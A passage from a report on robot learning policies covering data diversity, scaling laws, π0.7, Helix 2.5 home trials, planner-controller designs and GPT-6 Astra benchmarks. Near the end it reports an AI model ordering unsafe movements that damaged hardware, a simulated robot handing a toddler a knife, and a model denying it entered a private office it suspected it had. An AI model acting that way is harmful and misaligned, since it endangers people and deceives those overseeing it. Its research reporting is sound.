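Fine-tuning on mirrored scenes and on runs where the instruction changed late worked because the new data included cases where the old cue led to the wrong action. But someone first had to identify that cue. A developer who sends a robot into unfamiliar homes can't list every regularity in the demonstrations that might fail there. The alternative is to record demonstrations across so many places, objects and tasks that most accidental regularities no longer hold throughout the data, without anyone having to identify them.

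### Which shortcuts survive in a larger dataset

Suppose the laundry basket stands to the right of the sofa in a fraction $q$ of all homes. If a developer records demonstrations in $N$ randomly chosen homes, the probability that the pattern holds in every one of them is

$$q^N.$$

If the training data come from 32 homes, a pattern that holds in half of all homes will almost certainly fail in at least one of them. A pattern that holds in 90% of homes has a 3.4% chance of holding in all 32, and one that holds in 99% has a 72% chance. Bringing that 72% below 5% takes about 300 homes. Even then, one exception may not stop a large network from learning the pattern, since it can memorise the exception.

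If $q=1$, the pattern persists however large $N$ is. For example, every home in the dataset may have the same robot, with the same camera mounts, doing the same chore. Adding more homes like these does not train the policy to stop relying on any of the shared features. More homes also do little to reduce the drift that follows a policy's own mistakes, because skilled operators make few mistakes in any home, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover.

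### Thirty-two places with fifty demonstrations each

Lin and colleagues measured how performance in new environments grows with the variety of the demonstrations in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). People used a handheld gripper to record demonstrations of two main tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The team trained separate policies for each task, varying the number of objects, environments and demonstrations. Testers gave points for each stage of a task, and the team converted these to a score between 0 and 1.

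Policies generalised more easily to new objects than to new environments. When trained on demonstrations with 8 different objects in one environment, policies scored above 0.8 on unseen objects in both tasks, and with 32 objects they scored above 0.9. Scores rose more slowly with the number of training environments. The hardest test combined a new environment with a new object, and the training data for it came from up to 32 environments with a different object in each.

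Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 place-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. Following this approach, four people collected the data for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. Success rates in eight unfamiliar environments were 85.0% for pouring, 92.5% for the mouse task, 87.5% for folding towels and 90.0% for unplugging the charger.

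Lin and colleagues describe the trend as a power law. If $S$ is the score and $N$ the number of pairs, then

$$1-S \approx \beta N^{-\alpha}$$

for positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to score 0.99. With 32 pairs it scored 0.933, so reducing the shortfall from 0.067 to 0.01 would take about 37 times as many places. That works out to nearly four times as many for each halving of the shortfall. The prediction is also optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the shortfall keeps shrinking towards zero. The researchers had only six data points per curve, too few to estimate a floor.

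The policy needed pretraining on a large collection of ordinary images as well as varied robot data. When Lin and colleagues started its vision network from random weights instead of the pretrained ones, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. When they kept the pretrained weights but froze them, the score was 0.00, so the network also had to adapt to the task.

These experiments covered one task per policy, with no instruction to follow. The camera is mounted on the handheld gripper, so its position relative to the fingers was the same in all 32 places. We therefore can't infer from a high score in a new kitchen how a policy would perform if someone moved that camera by 3 centimetres.

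### Variety or volume

Training a multi-task model on several kinds of data makes it harder to tell what each contributes. To separate their effects in π0.5, Physical Intelligence removed one source at a time from the training data and measured the follow rate under conditions outside the training distribution. The follow rate is the share of trials in which the robot reached for the object named in the instruction.

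| Training data | Follow rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All sources | 94 |
| Without web data | 80 |
| Without data from other robots | 67 |
| Without data from many environments | 33 |

The 61-point loss without the multi-environment data fits the findings of Lin and colleagues. Web data also helped in this test, though less, even though they contain no robot movements. A robot can follow the instruction and then drop the object, so the follow rate is an upper limit on how often the behaviour was useful.

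Removing a data source reduces both the amount and the variety of training data. Ai and colleagues separated these effects using π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. They trained one version without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. The first version did much worse on short tasks that had no recorded training examples, while the random cut did far less damage. The team acknowledges that very large datasets are difficult to divide cleanly by diversity, but this experiment is better evidence that variety helps than a comparison between a small dataset and a large one.

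### Learning from mixed data without copying the mistakes

Collecting broadly also means collecting badly executed episodes. π0.7 learned from ordinary demonstrations, failed attempts, runs by earlier policies, videos of people and material from the web. Ordinary imitation learning would copy the bad episodes along with the good ones. Let $m$ describe how well an episode went. A policy that doesn't receive $m$ learns the mixture

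$$\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_m p(m\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid o,m).$$

If a certain fold goes wrong in 30% of the recordings, a policy that fits the data perfectly also gets it wrong 30% of the time. With $m$ as an input, the network can learn the good and bad behaviour separately, and the user can then ask for the good behaviour.

π0.7 therefore receives a much longer prompt than earlier VLAs. Besides the overall task it may contain:

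- the current subtask, such as "open the fridge door";
- the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a label for whether the robot is making a mistake;
- up to three subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later from different cameras;
- the type of motor command to produce.

During training, the team randomly left out parts of the prompt so that the model could work without them. In use, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the range in the data. A separate image generator produces the subgoal images and refreshes them at least every four seconds. Because it was built from a model trained on web images, it can produce scenes that are missing from the robot data. The policy then has the easier task of finding a movement that leads from the current image to the subgoal.

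To test the labels, Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed and trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Adding worse data kept improving performance with the labels but could reduce it without them. Failed and clumsy episodes also provide variation that data from more homes doesn't, because they contain states that a perfect demonstration never reaches. The team credits these episodes with making the policy more robust.

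### New kitchens, reversed habits and an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues tested instruction following in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. Each of the 14 scenarios consisted of three to six instructions in a row, such as to tidy objects, open furniture or wipe up a spill. π0.7 followed a considerably larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and its successor π0.6. On an office desk, all three models handled plain requests such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did better than the other two when asked for the object one would use to eat soup.

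A harder test of whether a policy follows language is an instruction that contradicts a pattern in its training data. In the training episodes for clearing a table, rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub. Researchers told the robot to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the training data for those two appliances only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 made much more progress than the older models on both tasks.

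Subgoal images were critical for the microwave task, however, because written instructions alone didn't overcome that habit, even in a model trained on so many tasks. The image generator could draw the food in the fridge because its own training data weren't tied to the robot's routine. The improvement seems to have come from this second, broader dataset, rather than from the policy no longer depending on its data.

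In the folding test, π0.7 had to fold shirts on a heavy two-armed UR5e, a robot on which the team had never recorded any folding. The laundry data came mostly from a pair of lighter arms fixed to a table. With subgoal images, the policy succeeded in 80% of its attempts. Ten expert operators, who had an average of 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt on this robot, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs. The policy also gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, whereas operators on the small robot had tilted the gripper. It therefore did more than replay recorded movements, although its training data covered both folding and the UR5e separately, and only the combination was new.

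### The air fryer

Ai and colleagues also asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no robot episodes. The task takes several stages and up to five minutes, and the model couldn't put the stages together from that instruction alone. It made good progress when a person coached it through them with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same coaching.

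The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy, a model that generates the next short instruction based on the scene. With this policy in place of the human coach, the robot did about as well, even though the researchers had recorded no new arm movements. Evidently, π0.7 could already carry out the individual steps but lacked the order in which to perform them.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the task may not have been entirely new to the model. Similar appliances appear in their videos of people and in the outside datasets they used. The data include so many scenes that related skills may also appear under another label or as an incidental part of another task. Ai and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say definitively which tasks the model has seen, but they argue that compositional generalisation means recombining familiar parts, and that a user has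 little reason to care whether the task was new if the robot cooks the potato.

That is a fair answer for the user, but it doesn't show how the model would handle an appliance whose parts move in an unfamiliar way. There is reasonable evidence that the training data lacked the combination of skills needed for the air fryer, which a claim about new combinations requires. There is little evidence that the data also lacked the individual skills, which a claim about new skills would require. Across the experiments, success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and mostly between 60% and 80% on new tasks and new pairings of task and robot.

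### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

The largest test in unfamiliar homes so far used Helix 2.5, a policy for humanoid robots from the California company Figure. Figure's chief executive announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). In the title of the company's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, "zero-shot" means that the robot had no training data from the homes or objects in the test. The robot had been trained on all three of the test's chores elsewhere.

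Figure first trained a network from random weights on Index, its dataset of human behaviour. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people in more than 100 countries had uploaded over 16 million videos through a phone app. Figure then fine-tuned the network separately for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, using data from places other than the 30 homes. It ran each of the three resulting policies in all 30 homes without changing the weights.

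Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure set before the tests began. The company kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the fine-tuning data, and used an AI model and then human reviewers to check for overlap. The robot had one minute per toy and three per towel, and a folded towel's corners had to lie within about an inch of each other. An unfinished chore earned no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

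For comparison, Figure trained a second set of policies on the same chore data, with the same architecture and settings but no pretraining on Index. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean developers' forum post, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Required for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
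| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall rate without pretraining as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

Scoring only whole chores is strict, and it makes differences in per-item success look larger. If each of 14 toys were an independent attempt, a 40% chance of collecting them all would mean about 94% success per toy, because $0.94^{14}\approx 0.4$. The 5% without Index would mean about 81% per toy. The same calculation for towels gives 89% per towel with Index and 54% without. Failures probably cluster in difficult homes, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that toys had the lowest score because there were so many of them. Under the same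 assumption, a robot that handles 19 toys out of 20 would still often fail to collect all 14.

The comparison isolates the effect of pretraining on Index well, but its baseline was weak. Figure's earlier Helix 02 started from a vision-language model, while this baseline was trained from scratch. In Lin and colleagues' pouring experiment, a vision network without pretraining was close to useless even with varied demonstrations. Any large visual dataset might therefore have produced some of the gain from 8% to 56%. A baseline that started from a vision-language model would have shown how much data on human behaviour adds to general visual pretraining.

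Helix 2.5 can be partly compared with Helix 02, which, Infobae reports, had learned one of the chores from data recorded where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 matched that success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much chore data, according to the same report, so the human videos in effect replaced data recorded on site.

Index also included the test chores, though Figure states that none of them makes up more than 1.90% of it. If the company trained on all 16 million videos and counted the share by video, that limit would still allow about 300,000 videos of people making beds. The test therefore varied the home, the furniture and the objects, while the chore and the robot's body stayed the same. Each chore also had its own policy, so the robot did not need an instruction specifying which of the three to do.

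Others in the industry say Figure AI's model can't generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Taken literally, that claim is hard to reconcile with the 237 chores the robot completed in homes it had never entered. The criticism would be fairer if it were about a fourth type of chore, which Figure did not test. Figure itself cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

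### A closing gap or a moving boundary

Besides running the home tests, Figure trained four models on nested portions of Index, the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. The error in predicting held-out actions fell steadily with each doubling of the data. From the smaller runs, the company forecast the largest run's error to within 0.54% of the whole range of variation. Optimists can argue that if task success follows the same curve, collecting more data will fix the remaining failures.

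The argument depends heavily on that "if". Prediction error on recorded data did not distinguish good driving policies from bad ones in the brake-light experiments, and Lin and colleagues found that it often did not track how well their robots performed. Their power law does describe behaviour in new places, so it is better evidence for optimism, but it also implies that the last few points of reliability require a great deal more data.

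The other view is that more data widen the training distribution, but policies still fail outside it. On this view, a policy does well in a new home because that home falls within the range of homes it has already seen, and it still fails when something changes that never varied in training. The camera experiments fit this view, and so does the finding that adding viewpoints made a policy worse when each task had its own viewpoint. The π0.7 results are harder to explain this way. Variety in its tasks improved its performance on tasks outside the recorded set, so diverse data can do more than help a policy interpolate between examples.

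The evidence suggests that broader training data help robots do household chores in new homes with new objects. Success rates have risen a great deal, and developers know roughly how to raise them further. The evidence is much weaker for new chores, new camera mounts and instructions that conflict with a routine. Nobody has shown that training in more varied homes helps with these. Testing Helix 2.5 with its cameras in different positions, or on a chore for which it has not been fine-tuned, could settle part of the question.

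A broadly trained model can lose its breadth during fine-tuning. π0.5 was trained on data from many homes and several kinds of robot, but after fine-tuning on LIBERO it usually failed when objects swapped places, and paired counterfactual demonstrations recovered only part of the lost performance. A workshop that buys such a model and fine-tunes it on a few hundred demonstrations from a single bench may therefore get a policy that works mainly at that bench.

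## Whether separating planning from control helps

When an owner fine-tunes a VLA at one bench, the model has to learn what the words refer to, where the object is and how the arm should move, all from the same few hundred recordings. Training these together gives the network many chances to mix up the cues. Giving part of the work to a separate planner and checking which failures disappear can help show whether the end-to-end design causes them. The object-centred game agents still failed on simplified games after a separate program had found the objects for them, so the benefit of a separate planner may be limited.

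### From a request to short commands

Robots used language models for planning before they used them for control. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces language-model planning to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. SayCan's language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag" and "navigate to the spill". Other software had to turn each step into movement, which turned out to be the harder part.

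In current systems, that other software is often a learned policy. π0.5 and π0.7 both work from short subtasks in words. w²VLA, the policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026), accepts only commands that consist of one skill and one object. In the paper's example, a user asks the robot to clear the table, put the produce on the blue plate and pour the contents of the mug into the bowl. An off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is given this request, a photograph and a list of the seven skills the policy has learned. It outputs eight commands, beginning with "pick up, banana" and "place into, blue plate". For the mug, it selects the version of "pick up" that grasps the handle. Because the list of skills is fixed, a program can reject an unknown skill before the arm moves.

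If $c$ is the command, the whole system is

$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell)=\sum_c \pi_{\text{control}}(a\mid o,c)\;\pi_{\text{plan}}(c\mid o,\ell).$$

The instruction $\ell$ affects the controller only through the command $c$. If the planner turns two wordings into the same command, the arm behaves identically under both. But the controller still receives the observation $o$, so a moved camera can disturb it as before.

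A planner can also check the scene after each command and try again. If each of the eight commands succeeds 90% of the time, the robot completes all eight $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the time. With one retry per command, each succeeds 99% of the time, and the robot completes all eight 92% of the time. The 92% figure assumes that the planner detects every failure, that nothing has broken or rolled away, and that the second attempt is independent of the first. A retry doesn't help if the controller responds to the same image with the same bad grasp.

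### Rewording costs nothing, a moved camera almost everything

Tsagkas and colleagues trained one w²VLA on all 40 LIBERO tasks and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that changes one condition at a time. The table gives w²VLA's success rates in per cent, next to figures for π0.5 that they took from another paper.

| Change | w²VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 96.9 |
| Instruction | 88.6 | 86.5 |
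| Noise | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Background | 87.5 | 95.2 |
| Lighting | 87.0 | 96.1 |
| Layout | 67.3 | 86.0 |
| Arm pose | 59.9 | 76.6 |
| Camera | 9.8 | 72.0 |

Rewording the instructions had no effect on w²VLA because its planner mapped each new phrase to the original command. But moving the camera cut its success rate by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%.

The reason is again the conversion from image to movement. To locate an object, w²VLA compares each patch of the image with the object's name and produces a heat map that is brightest where the match is best. The controller learns which arm movement to make for each position of the bright spot in the image, and that rule holds only for the training camera. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using depth and the camera's known position to convert the heat map into the robot's coordinates.

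The simulator also gave w²VLA the outline of each object in this test, because several LIBERO objects don't look like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box). This makes the camera result more informative, because the policy failed even with the target's exact location in the image. π0.5, which separates planning from control less, lost only 25 points. It is about 60 times larger and has been trained on data from many robots, so the comparison doesn't show which architecture is better. But it suggests that varied camera views in training matter more here than a clear separation between planner and controller.

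### The right object and the wrong movement

Separating the skill from the object clearly helped on a real arm. In each of four scenarios, the team recorded 16 demonstrations for each of two skill-object pairs, such as rotating a carrot by 90° and moving a banana back by 5 centimetres. They then swapped the objects and asked the robot, for example, to rotate the banana. A trial earned one point for the right object, one for the right movement and one for completing the task.

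On familiar pairs, w²VLA, π0.5 and a third policy called OTTER all scored between 93% and 96%. On swapped pairs, w²VLA scored 91.7%, π0.5 38.2% and OTTER 30.6%. Both π0.5 and OTTER reached for the banana but then usually moved it back, as in the demonstrations, because they had learned to choose the movement based on the object.

A command with separate slots for skill and object doesn't remove this shortcut by itself, because the controller also receives camera images, and a picture of a banana is enough to predict "move back". In one scenario, w²VLA scored only 58.3% on swapped pairs. Hiding the detailed image features in a random half of the training examples raised the score to 94.4%. But a version that processed the skill before the location scored 55.6% with the same treatment, so hiding the features wasn't sufficient either. Dividing the inputs helps only if the controller can't recover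 the withheld information from somewhere else.

Other failures occur after the policy has picked the right target. Fang, Zhang and colleagues reported that VLAs in unfamiliar situations often showed the right intention but failed to carry it out. Their 2025 benchmark of simulated tasks, INT-ACT, evaluates a policy's intention separately from its execution. A better planner can't fix such a failure, because the plan was correct. w²VLA failed in a similar way when Tsagkas and colleagues put three to five extra objects on the table. Its heat map still marked the right object, but the policy made proper contact with it in 66.7% of trials instead of 100%, sometimes closing the gripper in mid-air.

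### General-purpose models that direct the arm

A developer can also leave out the learned controller. In tests by Anthropic, general-purpose models could set motor torques directly, write controller code, train a controller with reinforcement learning, or steer a pretrained policy. To move a bowl, a model might write a program that estimates the bowl's position from the image, computes where the gripper should go and calls a function that moves it there. Conventional software works out the joint angles. The model can read the result, change the program and run it again.

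Until recently, this worked badly for manipulation. Anthropic's researchers found that frontier models completed between 0 and 5.5% of 40 LIBERO tasks, on a benchmark where fine-tuned VLAs often exceed 90%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better on other benchmarks. Nvidia researchers tested it on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks on which π0.5 scores 28.0%, in a study that *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) lists as *Astranomy*, by Yang, Khetan and Zhang. Astra succeeded in 74.8% of trials when run as an agent in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). In a simpler "direct" mode it reached 66.3%. The best specialised policy scored 51.0%, but that figure comes from the public leaderboard, not Nvidia's own runs.

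Shao (2026) reported in Fortune ("OpenAI disbands its robotics team") that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group because general models, including Astra, could be applied directly to robots.

By 5 December 2026, an agent called AMP1 led Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard with 86.0%. The scores of agents of this kind also drop less on long tasks. AMP1 fell from 86.8% on simple tasks to 79.1% on complex ones, while π0.5 fell from 29.7% to 13.5%. Cosmic and Phoenix, two systems that combine a conventional task-and-motion planner with pretrained models, scored 42.3% and 34.4%. They beat π0.5 with about a tenth of its parameters, though they and AMP1 also receive depth images, which π0.5 does not.

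In the direct mode, one network turns camera images into movements, with simple software underneath. That makes Astra about as end-to-end as π0.7 with its PD controller, so its score doesn't show that separate planning helps. The more important difference may be that nobody fine-tuned Astra on demonstrations from a narrow set of scenes, from which it could have learned shortcuts.

A test on tasks that require memory supports the same conclusion. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra chose the gripper's waypoints itself and succeeded in 737 of 800 trials (92.1%). A three-tier system that used Astra only as the planner had reached 79.1%, and the best learned policy on the leaderboard had reached 60.8%. The systems differ in several other respects, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure the effect of separating planning from control, but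 the result shows that Astra can do well on such tasks without a separate controller.

Astra's scores also depend on the software around it and on how much compute it is given. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra scored 57.1% on RoboLab with a standard amount of compute and 69.2% with ten times as much.

### RoboDojo

A single average hides how uneven Astra's abilities are. They show more clearly on *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks in five groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave Astra 50 trials of each task, with no learned policy between the model and the arms:

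1. The model receives three camera images, the positions of both grippers, the instruction and a short description of the task.
2. It calls a function with a target position, rotation or opening for one or both grippers. It has to estimate the target from the images, since it gets no depth measurements.
3. Fixed software checks whether the arm can reach the target, plans a path and follows it.
4. The model then receives new images and the distance between the requested and the actual position. It has up to 100 such turns.

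The table compares its success rates in per cent with those of the two best specialised policies.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.00 | 2.08 | 1.58 |
| Generalisation | 30.50 | 10.95 | 12.83 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 | 7.33 |
| Long | 8.25 | 19.50 | 32.25 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 | 20.42 |
| Average | 22.48 | 19.34 | 14.88 |

Astra beat all 40 public policies on average, but it still failed more than three times in four, which is too often to be reliable. It succeeded mostly in tasks that require knowledge. It solved an equation in 40% of trials and arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60%, while no specialised policy exceeded 5% on either task. In a task based on mahjong, it could pick the tile that matched the opponent's play but never completed the task, while GalaxeaVLA succeeded 90% of the time. Astra built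 a tower in 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In one tower trial, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next.

The comparison favours Astra a little, because the specialised policies never received the written task descriptions. However, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.88% through the same interface, so Astra's result must depend on the model's abilities as well as on the separation between language model and motion software.

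Zhang and colleagues also altered Astra's inputs in eight scenes that it had already solved. It succeeded in all eight with the images upside down, six with the images mirrored, six without the head camera, three with only the right wrist camera, and four with the axes of its coordinate system reversed. A policy with one learned rule for converting image positions into movements would be expected to keep reaching the wrong way in a mirrored image. Astra, however, can compare where the gripper went with where it was supposed to go. In one trial with reversed axes, it wrote that it had confused forward and backward, and then completed the task. The test used one trial per scene and no VLA for comparison, so it is evidence that such corrections happen but not that they are dependable.

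Surprisingly, giving Astra one example from a different layout of the same task lowered its success from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example contained images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it described the movement in words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have copied positions from the example into a scene where they were wrong, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a single example can lead a general-purpose model to repeat positions that don't fit the scene, as VLAs do after training on thousands of examples.

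The team's tests on real robots ended early. Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt.

### Good answers in text, mistakes in the room

A planner's judgement is limited by how accurately it perceives the scene. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written descriptions to respond to and as simulations in which the model controlled a robot.

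The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Poor vision alone can't explain these denials, because the model at least suspected the truth. The researchers designed the scenarios to surface failures, so these numbers don't estimate how often a household robot would do such things.

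A written scenario already contains the facts that a robot has to work out from its cameras. If the planner and controller are separate, a developer could test the planner on written requests and the controller on grasping, find both satisfactory, and still have a robot that picks up the wrong object for the wrong person.

Warning a model about a hazard doesn't ensure careful movement either. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which nine models wrote code for a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. In an extra experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

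### Speed, precision and cost

In Nvidia's study, Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to choose a movement in the direct mode. In that time, π0 on its fastest robot would have acted on 37 new sets of images. The delay hardly matters for a bowl that stays where it is, but a person or a rolling ball could have moved by then. Simulations can hide this problem because the physics can be paused while the model computes. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team did this for a 30-second run by a simulated humanoid, which needed 250 calls of 39.86 seconds each, or nearly 2.8 hours of computing. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University adds in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) that such models run on remote servers, so the robot needs a constant connection, and that small specialised models on board still have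 a place.

Nvidia's agent set-up did better than its direct mode but cost far more, at about $36.40 per successful task against $1.96. If these figures are total cost divided by successes, 100 attempts cost about $2,720 with the agent and $130 with the direct mode. The agent completes 8.5 more of those 100 tasks, so each extra success costs roughly $305.

These costs could fall quickly, because the interface causes part of them. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. New control software let the same model adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for another response. Successes rose from 5 to 10 out of 10 attempts, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

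Precision seems to be the harder problem. In the humanoid test, all nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Anthropic similarly found that a robot dog programmed by Claude models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

This makes it attractive to let the general model make the decisions and a fast learned policy handle the contact. The Galbot Team tried this with Astra and π0.5. Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the arm into a suitable position, then π0.5 took over. The pair succeeded in 48% of trials, but these covered only a subset of RoboDojo, so the result can't be compared directly with scores on the full benchmark.

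Such a pair can avoid some of a VLA's worst failures, because the general model can move the arm to a position from which the learned movement works. If a user changes the instruction midway, the general model could also order the kind of retreat that rescued most switches between the two bowls, then send π0.5 the new command. Once the learned policy takes over, though, it still has its usual weaknesses, including sensitivity to a displaced wrist camera.
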